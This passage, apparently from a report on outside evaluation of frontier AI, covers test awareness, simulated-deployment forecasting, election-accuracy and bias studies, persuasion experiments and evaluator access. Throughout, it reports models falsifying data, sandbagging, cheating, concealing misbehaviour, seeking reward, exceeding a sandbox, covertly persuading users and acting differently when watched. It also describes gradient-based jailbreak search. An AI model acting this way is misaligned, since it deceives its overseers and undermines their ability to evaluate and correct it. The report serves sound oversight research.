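Apollo Research decided that it had too little evidence for any formal conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the model's system card, which says that Apollo received an early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Ivanov reports that the model's evaluation awareness was so strong that Apollo gave it as a reason for being unable to assess the model's alignment properly. Apollo's *Scheming research*, which lists its assessments, says that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of the model. The entry is dated 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access.

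It was reasonable for Apollo to decline. If it had published low rates of deception, many readers would have concluded that the model was safe, but Apollo had no good way of knowing whether the rates were low because the model rarely deceives or because it recognized the tests. Experiments that might have answered this, such as editing the model's reasoning or steering the model, take time and require deeper access.

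Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance can't explain a difference that large, but awareness of being tested may explain at least part of it. Astra's reasoning showed signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Publishing the figures with this caveat, as Apollo did, seems more useful to an official than publishing nothing, provided that anyone who cites the figures includes the caveat.

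### Tests built from real conversations

Better simulations, such as UK AISI's, can remove clumsy details that give a test away, but they cannot make a dramatic task look ordinary. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI instead started from real conversations that people had with an older model. It deleted the older model's reply, had the new model write one, and counted how often the new replies contained each kind of bad behaviour. It used the results to forecast the new model's behaviour after release.

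Little in these conversations reveals a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests. The forecasts were fairly accurate. For 20 kinds of bad behaviour, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

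The method works better for common problems than for rare disasters. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything found in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million. Old conversations may also be a poor guide to what people will ask of a more capable model, or to how it will use capabilities its predecessor lacked.

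When the model being tested is an agent, the simulation must also invent the responses of files and websites, which seems to make it easier to recognise as a simulation. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found 34 serious cases of misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. The awareness shown in the reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement, though Astra could still have behaved better because it noticed tests without saying so.

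A more basic problem for outside evaluators is that they don't have the conversations. When OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outsider could therefore make a rough forecast of common misbehaviour in chat without the company's data. There is no such result for agents, which are the greater worry.

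### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, evaluators can observe how it behaves in real situations instead of predicting it. OpenAI runs automated checks for misbehaviour whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses tools. Such monitoring can reveal problems that testers didn't think to stage, but some of the harm may already have happened by then. It also relies partly on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's did. O'Brien wants the US government to develop monitoring standards and notes that NIST found existing methods to be at an early stage.

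Even after release, a model can behave differently when it expects to be watched. METR raised this problem in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. This reassured METR in one respect, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could worry more if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It does not think pre-release tests can distinguish such a model from a well-behaved one, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

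In July 2026, Apollo also published research on whether models are becoming better aligned or just better at doing what they think a grader rewards. It found that the training that companies use for their released models increases reward-seeking. If so, some of the recent fall in visible misbehaviour may last only while models expect to be graded.

Some of the most informative evidence about how models tend to behave has come from tests designed to measure something else. While UK AISI was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability, the model tried to cheat in 12% of samples. On one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert in AISI's own systems. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low". Its August risk report had already discussed the change, which Anthropic attributed to greater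 uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

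## Measuring accuracy, bias and influence on users

Charities, academics and journalists can check, without the developer's help, whether a chatbot gives the correct voter registration deadline. They can open the same product as everyone else, ask the question and look up the answer. This is much simpler than testing for deception or sabotage, which depends on staged situations that a model may detect are tests.

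### What chatbots told voters

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to resemble what voters really ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date. It also reports that 5.9% of answers contained a mistake that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

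On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The 14% average is therefore a poor guide to what users of any particular product would have seen.

Anthropic disputed Claude's result, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the American broadcaster NPR. The researchers had sent some of their questions through Anthropic's developer interface, which lets software query a model directly. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the interface with those on the public website and found them similar.

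Publishing the paired answers would let others judge that reply. Without them, the one-in-three figure is good evidence about the configuration the researchers tested but weaker evidence about the website voters use. Anthropic had also recently changed the website's default instructions to improve its responses to people who ask for voting advice, so repeating the comparison now might give a different result. Government evaluators face the same difficulty. AISI lists how to test whole systems, rather than models, as an open question for their international network.

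A second test used the developer interface for five of its six models. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported that 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5's score shows that a model can do well through a developer interface, but not whether Claude does better on its own website. The researchers asked each question only once and warned that voters might see different answers.

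States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) avoided the problem by testing the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained factual errors. In early 2026, neither product's answers contained any. But the second round covered three states instead of six, and Google stopped writing summaries partway through. At least 79 of the 402 answers in that round were only lists of links, which contained no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT's answers were also often incomplete, with candidates missing from 88.9% of its lists for governors' races.

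How a study defines failure matters as much as which product it tests. De la Fuente and colleagues found fault with 29% of English answers, but only 12% were inaccurate or out of date, which is close to Gardner's 13.9%. The other faulty answers left out something a voter needed. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much worse result from Forum AI, a group that builds automated evaluations. In its test, nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so more than half failed without containing a factual error.

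Most of these tests ask only one question, but NPR used follow-up prompts in its own test. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, some of which said that the voter was in a hurry, all but Gemini produced a list for at least some of the invented voters. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit that response and did not represent ordinary use. The objection is fair if the test is used to estimate how often voters receive such lists, but the test still shows that a little pressure can produce them.

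### Measuring bias in hiring tools

Bias is harder to measure than factual accuracy because the evaluator must first decide which differences between people count as unfair. For hiring tools, evaluators usually start with the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 14% of the women who apply and 20% of the men, the impact ratio for women is 14/20, or 0.7. By custom, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. That threshold comes from US federal guidelines of 1978.

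The ratio of selection rates is easy to calculate but can mislead. If a tool selects 14 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.70, but chance alone could easily produce that gap. The gap also looks much smaller if we compare rejection rates. The tool rejects 86% of women and 80% of men, and 80/86 is 0.93. Neither ratio explains why the gap exists.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that rely heavily on automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

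Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a company without a report is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers.

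Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. Job applicants have little reason to complain about software they don't know an employer has used.

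Even a published impact ratio does not show what caused a gap. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that evaluators should examine how an organisation designed and used a tool as well as its results. They wrote interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, and tried the method on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing assistance. The method could help locate the source of a gap, but it requires the organisation's cooperation, whereas calculating an impact ratio requires only its selection records. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a better process causes better outcomes.

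### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. In group A, 50 would do the job well, and in group B, 30 would. A tool selects 50 people from A, of whom 40 are suitable, and 30 from B, of whom 24 are suitable. The results look fair or unfair depending on the measure:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants selected | 50% | 30% |
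| Share of those selected who are suitable | 80% | 80% |
| Share of suitable applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants selected | 20% | 8.6% |

The second and third rows show equal treatment. But the impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.6, and an unsuitable applicant from A is more than twice as likely to get the job as one from B.

Better engineering cannot remove the conflict unless it makes the tool perfect. Let *p* be the share of a group that is suitable, *v* the share of selected people who are suitable, and *h* the share of suitable people whom the tool selects. The share of unsuitable people it selects, *f*, is then:

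*f* = *h* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *h* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *f* must also differ unless the tool never selects an unsuitable person. Even a perfect tool would select 50 people from A and 30 from B, so its impact ratio would still be 0.6. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

The employer could raise the ratio to 0.8 by selecting ten more people from B, but only six of the group's unselected applicants are suitable. Even if the tool found all six, the share of B's selected applicants who were suitable would fall from 80% to 75%.

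An evaluator can calculate all these figures but can't determine which one should be equal across the groups. That depends partly on why the groups differ. If group B's lower suitability reflects biased performance reviews, the 30 is wrong, and a tool that reproduces it continues the bias. If the job requires a licence that fewer people in B hold, an employer has a stronger case for accepting the gap. Choosing between the measures is therefore a decision for legislators or courts. New York's choice has a practical advantage because auditors don't need to know who would have done the job well, and employers rarely know that about people they rejected.

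### Measuring political bias

Political bias can't be measured by counting selection rates, so evaluators need people to judge the answers. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), Forum AI had experts in relevant fields mark whether answers about the news were neutral, using a shared set of standards. Their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Forum AI then built an automated judge to imitate the experts, which scored 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

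The automated judge can mark thousands of answers, but it can only be as fair as the standards it follows. For this reason, Forum AI chooses experts with a range of views. It publishes its standards but not its questions, so outsiders cannot check whether the questions favour one side.

The choice of questions can limit what a test shows about bias. In Gardner's study, hostile questions about candidates changed the sources that chatbots cited. Wikipedia and similar reference sites fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while the share from partisan outlets rose. But the researchers drew these questions from attacks on Democratic candidates. To test whether chatbots treat the parties differently, they would need to ask equally hostile questions about Republicans.

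### Persuasion in a single conversation

A chatbot can be accurate and still strongly influence what people believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four randomised experiments with 6,923 people that measured this influence. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

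The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. When the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours studying how it had beaten them.

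AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants largely could not tell when a persuader's claims were false. A persuasion test therefore also needs fact-checking, because a high score may come partly from falsehoods.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The 14.7-pence gap is a safer figure to quote than the threefold ratio, because the fundraisers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

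Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to hold a political conversation, whereas *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot service, had participants use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly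 persuasive conversation.

One open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). On that question alone, the covert effect might have been zero, but a more sensitive three-question scale detected a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

Part of the reason was that the covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users who were likely to encounter more mentions were no more persuaded.

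Timing may explain some of the gap too. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among users whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to make an argument in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times the overall figure, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is only suggestive because these users were not a random group.

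Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI can be when someone engages with it, which is closer to a capability, while Velez and colleagues measured the effect of one restrained attempt at manipulation. A company could influence users more by training a model to persuade or having it bring up politics more often, though users might notice. Even the restrained chatbot's users were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it.

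Velez and colleagues argue that outside auditors could catch covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. If a chatbot raised basic income in 3.4% of conversations, an auditor who held 100 conversations like those of the participants would have about a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. One mention would be weak evidence, since ordinary chatbots also discuss basic income. The auditor would need to compare the answers with earlier ones and use accounts that express different views, because this chatbot argued against whatever each user believed.

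### Differences across languages

De la Fuente and colleagues asked models the same questions about voting in English and Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish, but the drop was 7 points for GPT-5.5 and more than 20 for three others, so an evaluator can't estimate a model's Spanish score by subtracting a fixed amount from its English score.

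The gap also depended on the task. The models rejected false claims about elections in the questions about as often in Spanish as in English. The voting answers were more likely to have the basic facts right but leave out an exception or a required step.

Gardner reports that 32% of the Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. This comparison covers only four questions in three states. Gardner also reports that just 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were Spanish-language pages. Part of the problem may therefore be that election offices publish little in Spanish, which a developer could not fix by improving its model.

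### Tracing effects on society to one system

Governments want to know whether chatbots are changing elections or public opinion. To estimate that, an evaluator needs to know how often persuasive conversations happen and how much each one shifts people's views. If an open conversation moved people by 21 points and 1% of voters had one, the immediate effect across the electorate would be about 0.2 points.

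Developers hold the best data on how often such conversations occur. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put elections and voting at about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or roughly 25 of the 250,000 conversations analysed. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the share for elections and voting rose about tenfold by Election Day, to more than 5%. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding in less prominent contests, such as elections for judges. An average over all conversations could therefore miss the races in which a chatbot has most influence.

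Even with good usage data, causes are hard to establish. Fortune (2025) describes a study of chatbots during the 2024 presidential campaign. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the chatbots associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent", and associated Harris more with "charismatic" and "strategic". The researchers cautioned that the news had not necessarily caused these shifts. Showing that chatbots changed voters' minds would be harder still, because voters also follow the news, talk to each other and may use several chatbots. Campaigns have also begun writing material for chatbots to repeat, so a slanted answer may come from a campaign rather than the company that built the system.

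Random assignment solves this problem in an experiment, but detecting small effects requires very large samples. With 2,566 people completing the final survey, Velez and colleagues could not distinguish a 1-point shift from zero. Detecting it reliably with the same design would take about 37,000 people. Hackenburg and colleagues add that researchers need to know what AI persuasion replaces, since a voter who spends ten minutes with a chatbot might otherwise have spent that time watching a misleading advertisement.

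*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring so that the public can see how AI systems affect politics. Regular tests could show when a chatbot began answering differently. An evaluator could then look for a change in opinion polls, but the polls would also reflect other events that week.

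## What evaluators can establish at each level of access

Each further kind of access lets evaluators test new claims. They need little more than some ordinary accounts to catch a chatbot that pushes a political view, but to find out whether AI is speeding up a company's own research, they need unpublished figures from the company.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a taxonomy of evaluator access with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in mind. Developers who sign the Code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not specify what that involves. The taxonomy separates access to the model, information about the model, and time. Time matters because an evaluator who receives the weights only a few days before a report is due will have little chance to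 use them.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels. At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator has black-box access and minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 provides substantial information and a partial view of the model's internals ("grey-box" access), and might suit a model much more capable than its predecessor. AL3 provides comprehensive information and white-box access, for cases such as when a release decision depends on the results. They believe the levels correspond to what the Code calls best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. On that reading, a developer could follow "best practice" while showing outsiders little more than the model's outputs.

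### The access ladder

Each of these levels covers several kinds of access. The table below divides them more finely and gives one claim that each makes testable.

| Access | A claim the evaluator can now test |
|---|---|
| The public product | Customers get correct answers to a given set of questions |
| Open-ended queries before release | A particular jailbreak defeats the safeguards planned for launch |
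| Reasoning traces | The model failed a task because it held back, not because it lacked the skill |
| A version without safeguards | The model can complete a task that the public product refuses |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on a stated budget gives the model a dangerous skill |
| Activations and weights | The model behaves differently because it has recognised a test |
| Company documents | The company's evidence supports its published conclusion |
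| Staff and internal systems | AI is speeding up the company's own research |

Someone testing the public product can measure what customers get, but only after its release. Usage limits may keep them from running enough trials for a precise result, and filters hide what the underlying model can do. A developer can remove these obstacles by offering access before release, without the usual limits or filters. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access. An evaluator with both a filtered and an unfiltered version can also measure what the filters contribute, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

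Reasoning traces help explain a low score, as they did when o3 failed a chemistry test on purpose. They are weaker evidence for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can deliberately underperform without revealing it in its traces.

Grey-box access often includes log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who sees only its answers would have to ask the question about 900 times to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read off the 30% after asking once. This works less well for models that reason before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning the model produced in that run.

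Log-probabilities help even more with rare failures. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of starting its reply with a particular forbidden sentence, an evaluator counting outputs would need about a million trials to expect to see it once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate that probability without any trials by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. But the result covers only the exact wording the evaluator specifies, and a model can phrase the same instruction in many ways.

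An evaluator who can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, can test how close it is to having a skill. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hacking tasks and, after training on 200 worked examples, solves 50% of a new set. The original score understated what a determined attacker could achieve with the model. If the score stays at 5%, there is stronger evidence that the model can't be made to do these tasks, at least by attackers who can do a similar amount of training. Fine-tuning can also counter sandbagging, since it trains the model to give the right answers it was withholding.

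White-box access adds gradients, which estimate how a small change to any part of the input would affect the output. Suppose an attacker wants to add 20 tokens to a request so that the model complies. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to replace one of the 20. Someone with black-box access has to try them one by one, while gradients give a rough ranking of all two million in a single calculation. Evaluators can therefore search for jailbreaks much more efficiently, which makes a failed search better evidence that the safeguards are sound. White-box access also includes the model's activations, which the probing and steering experiments on test awareness required.

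Apollo Research proposes giving outside evaluators the same access to a model's internals as the developer's staff. The developer can do this without sending them the weights. In what Charnock and colleagues call structured access, the evaluator uses an interface to request operations such as probing, and the developer's computers carry them out. The evaluator has to trust that the interface ran the operation on the right model.

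Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this level of access without asking permission, and for as long as they like. The download does not include the training data, a record of the behaviour the developer rewarded, or earlier versions of the model. CAISI, for example, could not check whether Z.ai's training data contained the public coding tests on which GLM-5.2 did well. Outsiders also cannot easily rule out that a developer has trained a model to behave harmfully only after a rare trigger. An evaluator who has read a closed model's training records may know more about how it came to behave as it does than someone who has an open model's weights knows about that model.

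### Checking a company's reasoning

Evaluators with access to company documents can study the developer's argument as well as its model. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its case that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

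Evaluators who can read a developer's documents can find weaknesses in its argument even when the conclusion is right. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the summary of the results had counted a missing response as negative, and that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. An evaluator who had only tested the model would have missed the flaws, which could have mattered more when Anthropic assessed its next model.

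Private documents also let an evaluator judge whether a public statement gives a fair impression. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

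METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Evaluators could not have reached that judgement by querying the public models.

Some document reviews are much shallower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can find mistakes in the company's reasoning but has little chance of finding evidence the company left out.

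### Access at the end of 2025 and since

Few evaluators had reached the higher levels of access by the end of 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators often had only black-box access, information about the model that they could not verify, and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments relied on public information and products. When developers granted deeper access, they usually negotiated a separate contract each time, and the terms were rarely public.

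Some evaluators now get much more access. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, along with the redactions Anthropic proposed for the public version. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", much as GovAI had proposed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

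But some tests are still short. Apollo, for example, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. Tests that rely on deep access are also harder to repeat than benchmarks, because a second laboratory cannot easily reproduce weeks of conversations in another organization's office. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. (Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

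### AI Assurance Levels

Charnock and colleagues' levels describe the access evaluators receive. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

An AAL-1 audit runs for a limited time and mostly covers the properties of particular systems. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, so their conclusions hold only if that information is accurate and reasonably complete. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

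At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information and depend less on the company's statements. They also look at the risks of the company as a whole, including how it uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

At AAL-3, auditors take even fewer of the company's claims for granted. At AAL-4, they check continuously and can rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their conclusions. Neither level is feasible yet. To rule out deception, auditors would need a way to confirm that the records they see are complete and that the model they test is the one in use.

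Like tests of safeguards, audits can go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Slow-moving matters such as governance could have periodic deep reviews, with an extra review after a new release or serious incident, and automated checks could run continuously.

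### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models help build better models, which then help even more, capabilities could advance faster than governments or safety researchers can respond. Outsiders have little evidence about this because the research happens inside companies, often with models that nobody else can use.

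Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October, just over 11 weeks, and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team held about 15 interviews and saw data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's fuller list, which includes metrics from different stages of training and forecasts of a future model's results.

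METR still did not have the access an employee has. Its access to internal systems was restricted (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to, and relied on Anthropic's scores for them. The assessment went beyond AAL-1 because it drew on extensive internal evidence about Anthropic's research, but it was far from ruling out deception.

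The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR knew when each unreleased model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place those models on the same timeline as the public ones.

The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or how the index is built. Anyone building an index has to assume how task difficulty is spread, since a rise from 40% to 50% may take more or less progress than one from 80% to 90%. Fithian found a similar problem with METR's time horizons. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about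 equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later rise look larger.

METR combined the index with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted this limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

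### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Even a precise measure of progress would not show what caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, which nobody could have tested without Anthropic's compute records. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it put AI's share at roughly 80%, though it called this judgement substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, a doubled pace with 80% of the increase due to AI means that, without AI, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

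The interviewees gave different accounts. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence.

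AI could make people's own work 12 times faster but only about double the pace of progress. This would happen if that work used to take 55% of the time needed for each advance, and waiting for training runs and experiments took the other 45% and got no faster. Even infinitely fast staff would raise the overall speed-up only to about 2.2 times. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on the size of such bottlenecks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

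### What readers can and cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose where redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers can therefore examine METR's reasoning about the index, compare its estimates under different assumptions and test the released models themselves, but not the unreleased ones. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could support a different account, in which capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The scores of newer, unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, but readers have to accept those scores on trust. They have even less information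 about the internal training metrics.

The redactions matter because the index alone does not establish a doubling. Its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable assumptions, so METR's confidence in "about two" depends heavily on evidence that the public cannot see. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator could have reached a different view from the same material. METR acknowledges that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

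Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The rationale is reasonable, since an assessment of dangerous acceleration should not help other developers accelerate. But the redacted details are also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were justified on safety grounds alone.

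*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) argues that evaluators' verdicts are a poor substitute for evidence in a field this young. Readers can accept a financial auditor's signature without seeing the invoices because accountants largely agree on how to count revenue. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra thinks the field needs open argument over the evidence before it can develop standards like those in accounting.

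METR's assessment is good evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, and fairly good evidence that AI was a major cause. Officials should treat the factor of two as a well-informed team's considered judgement, not as a measurement.

### What developers risk

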